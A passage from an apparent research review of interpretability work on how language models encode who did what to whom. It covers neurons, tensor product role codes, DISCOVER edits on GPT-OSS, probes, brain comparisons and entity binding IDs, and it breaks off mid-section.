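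*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they do to a model's output. *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about password cracking and about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

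This makes it less likely that single neurons often mix the guard up with something irrelevant, but we can infer little from it about roles. A neuron that adds "John" could do so whether John hit someone or was hit, and other parts of the model would then have to record the difference.

Researchers at Goodfire reached similar conclusions about neurons. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that most neurons in a related model had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some did have several. In the same study, switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in most of the model's neurons at each token raised the model's prediction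 error by only 2.9%.

Even if each neuron has a clear function, the neurons' contributions can overlap in the residual stream. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The stream has far fewer dimensions than this, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. The neurons may not represent as many different concepts, however, since several may add the same one.

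Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division, with something like feature superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons include the greater need for compression in the stream and the excessive noise that overlap everywhere would cause. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still describe neurons as contributing to several features. But they too locate a source of interference in the stream, because even perfectly separated features would have to pass through its limited number of dimensions. The November results on neurons therefore don't show how much crosstalk there is in the stream, through which the guard's and the nurse's roles would have to pass to reach later layers.

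### Can distributed codes keep objects apart?

A distributed code represents each thing by a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks with such codes struggle to keep objects separate. In their version of the binding problem, a picture of a red apple and a green pear activates the same four features as a picture of a green apple and a red pear. They call this the superposition catastrophe, a term from von der Malsburg. Despite the name, it does not require feature superposition, because the ambiguity would remain even if all four features had perpendicular directions.

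A simple network could avoid the ambiguity by learning a separate feature for each object, such as one for a red apple and another for a red pear. Greff and colleagues object that the objects would lack a common format, which would make them hard to compare. Separately learned vectors for pairs such as "guard-as-agent" have the same weakness.

Greff and colleagues propose ways for vectors to represent several objects. One is to give each object its own slot, a separate part of the representation. Another is the tensor product. They also suggest that room for a few objects may be enough, since estimates for human working memory range from three to nine. But they doubt that networks will learn to separate objects without a design that encourages it. Transformers already have some of this encouragement because they keep a vector for each token, and Greff and colleagues count attention models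 among the systems with slots.

Later results with simpler networks are harder to reconcile with their doubt. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a single vector, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. The vector had 256 entries and had to hold the whole sequence, with no separate slots for the numbers. Zhang and McCoy then fitted a tensor product code to these vectors, with the six positions as roles, and replaced the originals with the fitted vectors. On average, the networks still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. Ordinary training had therefore produced a distributed code that binds six items to their positions, although the task was narrow and the networks were trained on tens of thousands of examples.

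The same formula fits sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models built to represent whole sentences, and over 60% in three language models. But every sentence was active, so the subject was always the agent. The fit therefore cannot show whether the models had recorded the grammatical subject or the agent.

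## Comparing how models and people represent role-reversed sentences

In a passive sentence, the subject is not the agent, so passives can show which of the two a model's vectors reflect. If the vectors reflect the agent, "the lawyer saved the author" should be closer to "the author was saved by the lawyer" than to "the author saved the lawyer". Denning and colleagues tested this with four language models and asked people to judge the same sentences.

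### Similarity in four language models

The first experiment used 94 active sentences, each with four variants. The table shows how models and people ranked the variants by similarity to the original.

| Variant of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Grammar | Main words | Rank in all four models | Rank for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | Active | Same | 1 | Joint last |
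| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | Passive | Same | 2 | Joint first |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | Active | Synonyms | 3 | Joint first |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | Passive | Synonyms | 4 | Joint last |

The models were BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019), Llama 2 (2023) and Persimmon (2023). The largest has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. All four were trained mainly to predict words, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Denning and colleagues took one vector per sentence from the residual stream and compared the vectors by their cosine. In three of the models, they took the vector at the full stop, where the model has the whole sentence available. BERT's attention heads can also attend to later words, so for BERT they used a marker that precedes every sentence.

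In all four models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the passive sentence was, even though the passive sentence kept the original meaning. The effect was least consistent in Llama 2, but Denning and colleagues estimated that it would still appear in 77% to 91% of such sentence sets. The 117 people in the analysis showed the opposite pattern. They rated the passive sentence and the version with synonyms as equally similar to the original, and the reversed sentence as no more similar to it than the version that changed everything.

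A bag of concepts would explain much of the models' ranking, because the reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, the passive adds "was" and "by", and the other two sentences replace all the main words. The first experiment therefore cannot show whether the vectors reflect grammar or just shared words.

To reduce this problem, a second experiment used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 constructions such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The recipient counted as the patient. Pairs with the same roles sometimes shared more words than reversed pairs and sometimes fewer. The more two sentences differed in grammar, the further apart their vectors were. As expected, same-role pairs were closer than reversed pairs when the sentences had a single grammatical difference, but only in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. With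 two or three differences, roles had no reliable effect in three of the models, and in GPT-2 the reversed pairs were closer.

Reversed pairs were also closer in every model when the researchers counted no grammatical difference. But this comparison favours reversed pairs, because they can share exactly the same construction, while any two different sentences with the same words and roles must differ in construction.

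People rated pairs with the same roles as more similar whether the sentences had one, two or three grammatical differences. They agreed less than in the first experiment, perhaps because some of these sentences are awkward. For pairs with one or two differences, 70.3% of participants gave the same-role pair the higher rating.

These results matter for any system that compares messages by the similarity of their vectors. A filter that used vectors like these to find messages close to "the guard struck the nurse" would probably rank "the nurse struck the guard" above "the nurse was struck by the guard". We can learn less from them about current chatbots, because the models tested are several years old and had no chatbot training. Denning and colleagues saw no improvement with size among their four models, but they leave open whether larger models or other kinds of training would change the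 result.

### Similarity in the brain

People gave their ratings by comparing two sentences, whereas the models processed one sentence at a time. Brain scans allow a closer comparison. Frankland and Greene found in 2015 that a classifier could read information about agents and patients from activity in the temporal lobe. Their study did not show how much roles affect the overall pattern of brain activity, or whether language models have a similar pattern.

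Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared models with people in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. (This is James Fodor, not the Fodor who wrote with Pylyshyn.) They scanned 39 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding seven for poor answers to comprehension questions and two for moving their heads. Participants read 108 sentences, usually four times each. The sentences formed six sets that reused many of the same words. One set contained "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment", along with versions that changed the verb or added details.

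The researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was for each pair of sentences. They did the same with each model's representations and correlated the two lists of similarities. A model scores well if sentences it represents as similar also produce similar brain activity. Across all 5,778 pairs, averages of word vectors did about as well as transformers, because the sentences in most pairs have different topics and share almost no words. The informative comparison uses only the 918 pairs in which both sentences come from the same set.

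| Representation | Correlation with activity in the brain's language areas | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers, average of five | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate similarity | (not tested) | 0.838 |

The negative scores come mainly from sentences with swapped participants. An average of word vectors makes these pairs look very similar, while the brain activity was relatively different. The last two representations in the comparison encode roles explicitly. One is a graph that links each participant to the action. For the other, GPT-4 labelled the parts of each sentence as agent, patient, place and so on, and the researchers averaged the word vectors within each role. They then compared two sentences role by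 role, so that a director who acts did not match a director who is acted upon. Before the study, they predicted that this method would beat the transformers and that the transformers would beat the plain average.

All the correlations with brain activity are small, partly because scans are noisy. Even the ratings, which 502 other people gave online, had almost no correlation with the brain activity. If people's judgements of meaning do not match the scans, a transformer's poor match is weak evidence that it represents meaning badly. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. The transformers matched the ratings almost as well as the method with a vector for each role did.

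The sentences were also all active, so the study can show that the brain distinguishes the positions in a sentence, but not that it separates agents from subjects. Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that, in such comparisons generally, a match between a model and the brain does not by itself identify a mechanism. The better score for separate role vectors therefore does not mean that the brain stores one vector per role.

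Fodor and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that language models do not track roles at all. A reader could easily draw that conclusion from the headline of Dolan's (2026) PsyPost news article on the study, *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't*. GPT-4, itself a transformer, supplied the role labels for the study's most successful method. When the researchers asked it directly how similar two sentences were, its answers matched people's ratings better than any other measure they tried.

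### What a classifier can read

Denning and colleagues also tested whether their four models held role information that overall similarity might hide. They used a linear classifier to detect whether two sentences about giving had the same roles or reversed ones. They trained it on ten of the 12 constructions and tested it on pairs from the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing those two. Guessing would be right half the time.

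Most of the scores for vectors from the residual stream were below 60%, though many were reliably above chance. The best came from the fifth layer of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.6% to 73.8%. That score is an average across pairs of constructions, whose individual scores ranged from 33% to 100%. In 36% of cases the classifier did no better than chance, probably because it had learned something about particular constructions that did not apply to the others.

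The method may also have missed information that the sentence vectors contained. In the journal version, the classifier received the absolute difference between two sentence vectors, entry by entry. Suppose that vectors have two entries, and the model adds 1 to both if the man is the agent or subtracts 1 from both if the woman is. If the sentence is passive, the model also adds 3 to the first entry and subtracts 3 from the second. The entries then always sum to 2 for the man and −2 for the woman, so a probe could identify the agent perfectly. But for an active and a passive sentence, the absolute difference is (3, 3) if the agent is the same and (5, 1) or (1, 5) if the agents differ. Since (3, 3) lies halfway between the other two points, no straight line can separate same-agent pairs from different-agent pairs.

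The details of the input seem to matter. In the 2025 version of the study, Denning and colleagues used the signed difference, and the interval for the same GPT-2 layer was lower, from 59.4% to 66.7%.

Attention heads gave much clearer results. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues used ten attention weights per sentence, such as the weight from the verb to each person. They tested only BERT because some of these weights go from an earlier word to a later one, which the other three models do not allow. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79%. Grammar hardly affected its accuracy, which was 80.1% for pairs with none of the counted grammatical differences and 78.4% for pairs with three. In most constructions, the weight from the verb to the agent was higher than the weight to the patient, whether the agent was the subject or came at the end after "by".

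A simple calculation shows how a head could distinguish the roles so well even though the residual stream hardly reflects them. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to the agent and 0.3 to the patient and copies their vectors unchanged. With guard = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3), it adds (1.5, 1.5) to the stream if the guard is the agent and (1.2, 2.1) if the nurse is. Although the agent's weight is twice the patient's, the two results have a cosine of 0.96. The stream also contains the output of every other head and layer, which could easily obscure the difference.

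Denning and colleagues consider several other explanations. The information may be at tokens they did not test, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. It may also be specific to each verb, as in a "strike-agent" role, which a classifier that had to work across verbs would miss. They think it less likely that the model uses the roles briefly to predict a word and then discards them, because this should still leave sentences with the same roles somewhat closer together.

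Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, found more role information in the residual stream, but used easier text. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles, the largest with 57 million parameters excluding its word vectors. They then gave the models a question and a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" and "The dog took a long walk in the park", and used a linear readout to mark the words that answered the question. The F1 score measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

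| Model | Random layers | Layers frozen after training on Wikipedia | All layers trained on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| Largest | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The middle column gives the main result. In the largest model, learning to predict words on Wikipedia added 18.6 points compared with random layers. This was 47% of the combined gain from this and training on the questions, compared with 60% for the smallest model. The share fell because larger models gained more from training on the questions.

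The researchers still trained the frozen models' word vectors. These vectors alone cannot record roles, but changing them can affect how the frozen layers process the words. In a stricter test, Griffiths and Musolesi trained only the readout and the vector for the marker between question and sentence. The advantage over random layers was then statistically significant only in the two largest models.

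Griffiths and Musolesi used everyday sentences, in which the meanings of the words often reveal the roles. The word "who" suggests a person or an animal, and in a sentence about a dog taking a walk, only the dog can be the agent. Denning and colleagues deliberately used sentences in which either person could be the agent. The frozen models' scores therefore show that ordinary training produces information that helps to find agents, but not that the models would find the attacker when a nurse strikes a guard.

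### When roles change the output

Probes cannot show whether a model acts on what they find, so some researchers have looked at its predictions instead. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared "which customer the waitress served" with "which waitress the customer served". If a model takes account of the roles, it should find "served" less likely in the second. They measured this with surprisal:

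surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6. The researchers subtracted the verb's surprisal in the plausible sentence from its surprisal in the implausible one, so a positive result means the swap made the verb less expected.

They tested seven versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a later model similar to BERT. Swapping the two people had less effect than replacing one of them with someone who did not fit the verb, and in the smallest GPT-2 the swap had no clear effect. People's first reactions are similar, although they do notice the problem later. The brain usually produces a stronger electrical response about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, but earlier experiments had found little difference in this response between sentences like these two.

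The models reacted much more strongly to a change in the form of the verb, as in "the hearty meal was devouring" instead of "was devoured". This change also reverses the meal's role, but people's early brain response to it is just as weak as their response to the other kind of reversal. Lee and colleagues conclude that people seem to process the two kinds of reversal in the same way, but the models do not and probably rely on cues from particular words.

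They also examined the attention head in the smallest GPT-2 that gave the most weight from the verb to its subject. In the plausible sentences, it gave the subject 0.53 and the object 0.18, and the weights were almost the same in the swapped ones. Yet a probe at the verb could hardly distinguish plausible verbs from implausible ones. Similar probes reached about 70% in larger versions of GPT-2 and BERT, and between 80% and 90% in RoBERTa. The small model apparently identified the subject but made little use of it when processing the verb. However, the attention test used only active clauses, so the head may simply attend to the noun before the verb.

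Even a clear effect on surprisal would not prove that a model represents agents. "Waitress served" is probably a more common sequence of words than "customer served", and a model could rely on that frequency without representing roles. The test also depends on people having typical roles, so it could not be used for two chefs, or for a guard and a nurse if a reader considers them equally likely to strike each other.

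Asking models directly avoids this limitation. In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave language models four worked examples and then asked whether a noun was an agent or a patient. Some of their sentences had the same grammar but different roles, such as "this author writes easily" and "this passage writes easily". Others forced a noun into an unusual role, as in "something writes this author easily". The best model, a version of GPT-3, did extremely well on all of them, so it could use both the noun's meaning and its position. The test had no passive sentences, which would have put the two into conflict in a different way.

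Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off neurons that responded selectively to agents. This reduced the score on questions about agents by 2.9 percentage points in the smallest model and 1.9 in the second smallest, but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger models. They interpret this as a sign that larger models spread the information over many neurons, some of which interfere with each other.

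This experiment provides little evidence about whether the trained models use their agent neurons. The researchers switched those neurons off before training the models on the questions, so the remaining neurons could learn to replace them. The figures also come from a single run for each model. The percentages suggest that the test had about a hundred questions on agents, in which case the reductions in the two smaller models would amount to only two or three answers. The shift from harm to benefit is better supported, because Griffiths and Musolesi found it again in versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of models, with five runs each.

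### Why the results can all hold

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models represent roles because they measure different things. Suppose a sentence vector has only three entries. The first is 10 for any sentence about a guard striking a nurse or a nurse striking a guard. The second is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one. The third is 1 if the guard is the agent and −1 if the nurse is.

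| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The guard struck the nurse | (10, 3, 1) | 1 |
| The nurse struck the guard | (10, 3, −1) | 0.98 |
| The nurse was struck by the guard | (10, −3, 1) | 0.84 |

The reversed sentence is closer than the passive one, as in Denning and colleagues' first experiment. Yet a probe could identify the agent every time from the third entry. The role has little effect on overall similarity because it makes up less than 1% of the vector's squared length. The probe's accuracy depends instead on how clearly the role stands out from whatever else affects the same direction. If other information added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the third entry, the probe would still be right about 69% of the time.

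Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' vectors to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. A space with 1% to 3% of the original number of dimensions predicted it as well as the full vectors did. The directions in this smaller space differed from those along which the vectors varied most. The study did not test roles, but it shows that directions irrelevant to the question can dominate a comparison of whole vectors.

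This also explains how GPT-4 could label roles correctly for Fodor and colleagues while the sentence vectors of other transformers poorly matched the brain. A model answering a question about roles can pick out the relevant information wherever it is, but cosine similarity weights every direction by its size, whether or not it carries role information.

Neither measure shows whether the model uses the role. Suppose a later layer calculates how dangerous a message is as one tenth of the first entry. All three sentences then get a score of 1 regardless of the third entry, even though the probe still finds the agent perfectly. Making the third entry 20 times larger would move the reversed sentence far from the original without changing the danger score. An intervention would reveal that the layer doesn't use the role, because changing the sign of the third entry would leave the score at 1.

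## Fitting role codes to language models and editing them

Changing the role in a vector of three numbers is easy if we chose what each number means. In a real language model, the role may be spread over thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance how to change them. McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, searches for a tensor product code that closely matches a network's activations. If it finds one, the code gives the exact numbers to subtract and add to change a single role.

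### How DISCOVER works

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers choose the fillers and roles. For "the spy helped the poet", they might pair "spy" with subject, "helped" with verb and "poet" with object.
2. They run many inputs through the network and train a code to match its activations. Training adjusts the filler vectors fᵢ, the role vectors rᵢ, the matrix W and the fixed vector b until W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b is as close to the activations as possible. The network itself does not change.
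3. For new inputs, they replace the network's activations with the fitted code and let the rest of the network produce an output.
4. They count how often the whole output is correct.

Checking the output matters because a code can match the activations imperfectly and still keep everything the network uses. In one of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks, which reversed sequences of numbers, the fitted code explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, but the network still reversed every test sequence correctly when it worked from the code.

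DISCOVER can also fail, which makes its successes more informative. McCoy and colleagues trained ten small recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the code led to the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten networks. Counting positions only from the left worked poorly, and so did a bag of words, in which every letter has the same role. A scheme that defined roles by a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on position, even though it had 729 roles.

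The bag of words fitted much better when McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant. Most of these networks still kept some information about the original order but relied on it less. Similarly, recording who struck whom would do little to help a filter that learns only to flag violent messages.

### Replacing the activations of GPT-OSS

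McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and converting sentences from active to passive, from past to present tense, and from statements to questions. The model got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and more than 96% of the items in each of the other tasks.

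The researchers fitted a separate code to each of 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors at every token that could differ between prompts and left the fixed instructions unchanged. GPT-OSS therefore had to answer without any of its own vectors for the sentence or sum.

The best code assumed that each token stores itself and all the words before it. In "the spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" would contain "spy" in a role that combines the spy's position (subject noun) with the current word's position (object noun). With this code, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of its normal level on all six tasks, with the largest gap on arithmetic. Codes in which each token stored only itself did worse, so GPT-OSS seems to rely on the information tokens store about earlier words.

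The bag of words also did worse on all six tasks, even though it kept some information about word order here. Each token had its own bag, containing the current word and all earlier ones. At the second word of "the guard struck the nurse", the bag contains "guard" but not "nurse", so the model could have worked out the order by comparing the bags at different tokens. The bags for "the nurse struck the guard" are the same only at the first "the" and from the last word onwards.

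A code based on position in the sentence was a much stronger alternative. On the three language tasks, it did only slightly worse than the code based on grammar, which also had more roles (1,130 against 993 for the passives). The fit alone is therefore weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles rather than word order.

### Editing one role

Because the code is a sum, an edit can remove one pair and add another. Suppose GPT-OSS has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. To move "polite" from the object to the subject, the edit is

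new = old − W(polite ⊗ object adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject adjective)

If the edit works, the model writes "The polite economists stop the tourists", although the input described the tourists as polite. The edit has to change several tokens because later words also store the adjective and its role. Such edits succeeded 98% of the time.

Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, the average accuracy was 90.3%. McCoy and colleagues give no separate averages for fillers and roles, but they do report these examples:

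| What changes | Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | A number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Filler | A letter in a list | 99% |
| Filler | How often a program repeats a list | 100% |
| Filler | Which function a program calls | 95% |
| Filler | Which variable the function receives | 96% |
| Role | Two numbers swap places | 97.8% |
| Role | A letter moves to another list | 95.0% |
| Role | An adjective moves from object to subject | 98.0% |
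| Role | A prepositional phrase moves from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Role | A relative clause moves from object to subject | 95.8% |

The filler edits in the table average 97.6% and the role edits 95.2%. Nearly all of them scored above the overall average, so the edits not in the table probably scored lower.

When the researchers edited only the vector at the word itself, filler edits worked almost as well as before, but role edits became much less accurate. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word and spreads information about its role over several tokens. A tool that inspected only the vector at "guard" could therefore identify the guard but miss what the guard did.

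McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the role edits merely moved words to a different position. In both of these sentences, "popular" can move from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian"
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian"

The grammatical change is different, however. In the sentence about the dancer behind the tutor, the adjective moves from the subject phrase to the object. In the other sentence, it moves from the object to the phrase after it. If the edits only changed positions, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. With the right edit, accuracy was between 94% and 100%. With the other sentence's edit, it was at most 7% for sentences like these and between 0% and 61% for sentences with relative clauses, so position may still play a part in the latter. These results are better evidence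 for grammatical roles than the quality of the fit is.

A similar edit could reverse an attack. Turning "the guard struck the nurse" into "the nurse struck the guard" requires the change

(nurse − guard) ⊗ (agent − patient)

With the earlier vectors, this is (−1, 2) ⊗ (1, −1) = [[−1, 1], [2, −2]]. Adding it to [[2, 1], [1, 3]] gives [[1, 2], [3, 1]], the code for the reversed sentence. The change is small when either the two people or the two roles are similar. The sentence edits that McCoy and colleagues describe test this less directly, because they move adjectives and phrases or replace one noun with another, such as "spy" with "astronaut".

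### Combinations that the code has not seen

A good fit does not show that the network multiplies fillers by roles. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the fitted code can use a separate vector for every pair, such as "scientist-as-subject". McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network that used a random, unrelated vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted this network almost perfectly on familiar pairs but failed completely on new ones. It also handled new pairs when they built a network as a tensor product code.

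The researchers therefore refitted the code for GPT-OSS without certain pairs and tested it on inputs that contained them. With two missing pairs, guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results on the examples they used to tune the method. The penalty is an extra training term that pushes the code towards using few dimensions, which makes it harder to learn a separate vector for each pair.

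| Task | Without the penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 79% | 94% |
| Python programs | 93% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 100% | 100% |
| Past to present | 100% | 100% |
| Statement to question | 100% | 100% |

On separate test examples, performance with several pairs missing was again much better than guessing for every task except arithmetic. The results for sentences are especially convincing because they did not depend on the penalty.

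When McCoy and colleagues fitted codes to single vectors at the full stop, with five pairs missing, the codes for three language models got nothing right without the penalty and between 86% and 90% right with it. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The codes could predict the missing pairs only if the models' vectors for those pairs were related to their vectors for other pairs, so the failure without the penalty probably reflects how the researchers fitted the codes.

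This test leaves pairs out of the code's training only. GPT-OSS's own training data surely included many sentences with a scientist as the subject. Success on this test shows that the model's vectors for familiar combinations follow a common pattern, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a kind of attacker that was absent from its training data.

### What role codes explain about other tools

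Zhang and McCoy looked at simpler sentences, such as "the linguist will see the chef". They combined 77 occupations, including nurses and doctors, with the verbs "see", "help", "visit", "teach" and "call", which gives 29,645 sentences. They then measured how much of the variation in each model's sentence vectors a code with the roles subject, verb and object could explain:

| Model | Type | Variation explained |
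|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 94.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 70.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 64.4% |

Embedding models are trained to summarise a text in one vector. For the language models, Zhang and McCoy used the vector at the full stop, which is not trained to summarise the text. They suggest that this may be why the fit was worse.

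Even at 94%, we can't tell how clearly a model separates the subject from the object. Suppose the subject and object role vectors have length 1 and overlap by c, the nouns vary independently, and W preserves distances. A bag of concepts, which ignores roles, would then explain (1 + c)/2 of the variation that comes from the nouns. This is half if the role vectors are perpendicular and 95% if they overlap by 0.9.

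Probes give a clearer answer. A linear probe for the subject would normally need its own training, but Zhang and McCoy calculated one from the fitted code. If h is the sentence vector, the probe undoes W as well as possible with an approximate inverse, W⁺, and then applies the unbinding vector u for the subject:

estimated subject = W⁺(h − b) · u

The dot product of this estimate with each of the 77 occupation vectors gives a score, and the occupation with the highest score is the answer. The steps that produce the scores are linear, so they combine into a single linear probe. In ModernBERT, probes calculated this way identified the subject in 89.6% of sentences and the object in 91.5%, compared with 99.3% and 96.5% for probes trained in the usual way. In EmbeddingGemma, the calculated probes were right at least 99.8% of the time. A bag of concepts could not have produced these results, because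 it doesn't record which occupation is the subject and which is the object.

The probes for subject and object use the same occupation vectors and differ only in u. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) applies the same principle to a network trained on the board game Othello. Its probe learns 64 vectors for the squares and three for the states (empty, current player's piece and opponent's piece), instead of a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations.

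Zhang and McCoy also used the code to build sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can interpret. Their version had one feature for each pair, such as "linguist as subject", and calculated that feature's strength by unbinding the subject and comparing the result with "linguist". In every model, a feature was on average stronger in a random sentence with its pair than in one without it at least 94.9% of the time. Ordinary sparse autoencoders scored between 72.5% and 97.9%. This comparison favours the role code because it had the correct pairs during fitting.

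The result matters for the debate about whether networks store filler-role pairs separately. A model that multiplies fillers by roles would produce a feature for "linguist as subject", so finding that feature doesn't show that the model has learned the pair as a single concept.

### Whether the role is subject or agent

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the roles. That causes little trouble in Othello, where the rules define the squares, but for sentences, several sets of roles may fit. McCoy and colleagues point out that a code with more detailed roles than the network uses can fit it perfectly. For example, if a network encodes positions only from the left, a code that uses positions from both ends will also fit, because it can ignore the position from the right.

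Successful edits reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small trained networks and found many explanations that passed strict causal tests, including some that assumed different algorithms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a common statistical problem in the field, along with measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Both problems arise if someone treats the fitted subject role as a record of who acted.

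Every sentence that Zhang and McCoy fitted was active, and so was every input sentence in the three language tasks for GPT-OSS, so each verb's subject was also its agent. Renaming "subject" to "agent" and "object" to "patient" throughout would leave every vector and score unchanged. The relative clauses do not separate subject from agent either, because they were also active. In "the swimmer who the politician advised", the politician comes second but is both the subject and the agent of "advised".

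Converting sentences to the passive doesn't fully answer this objection. GPT-OSS has to turn "The spy helped the poet" into "The poet was helped by the spy", where the spy is still the agent but no longer the subject. The model could do this without representing who helped whom, by following a purely grammatical rule that swaps the subject and object phrases and puts "was" before the verb and "by" after it. The task does show that GPT-OSS can find complete subject and object phrases, even long ones, and that these edits can change their contents.

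GPT-OSS processes text from left to right, so the vector at "spy" cannot encode who acted unless the instructions make an active sentence likely. Any other record of the agent can appear only in vectors at the verb or later.

In an activation patching experiment, Zhang and McCoy had language models complete the passive sentence "the student will be seen by the" after reading "the linguist will see the student". Patches calculated from the role code had almost exactly the same effects as patches from a real second run, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. The correct answer, "linguist", is the agent, but it is also the only other person in the text, so a model could find it by choosing the person the second sentence has not mentioned yet.

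McCoy and colleagues did include passive sentences in another experiment, which studied the vectors at the full stop in seven language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector. For sentences with varied grammar, a code based on each word's position from both ends of the sentence worked better than one based on grammatical links, even when the network had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector therefore seems to store mainly word order. A later layer could still identify the agent, but it would have to compute it from that order and the words "was" and "by". This fits the finding by Denning and colleagues that models place a sentence closer to its role-reversed version than to its passive.

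None of the codes in that experiment used agent and patient as roles. Griffiths and Musolesi did label words with these roles in their small models. When they plotted the final layer in two dimensions, agents formed a partly separate cluster, while most other roles overlapped. But the plots showed less than a fifth of the variation in the vectors, so they could easily have failed to show a clearer separation. Griffiths and Musolesi also did not test whether agents cluster together when some of them are not subjects.

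A better test would fit two codes to the same mixture of active and passive sentences, one with subject and object as roles and the other with agent and patient. To distinguish the codes, researchers could use active sentences to learn an edit that replaces the guard with the porter in the role the guard has in "the guard struck the nurse". They would then apply the edit after the model has read "the nurse was struck by the guard" and ask it who struck the nurse. The model should answer "the porter" if the role is agent, but the edit should fail if the role is subject, because the guard is not the subject of the passive sentence.

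## How models keep several people in a text apart

A report of a fight may name a guard, a nurse, a visitor and a porter, and describe where each was, what each did and who had the weapon. A model that reads it has to record which details belong to whom, as well as who acted on whom in each event. Most experiments on this use simpler facts, such as where people live.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, told language models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked for Bob's city. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of each pair:

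vector at a name = name + name tag k

vector at a country = country + country tag k

The number k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag has the same number as Bob's.

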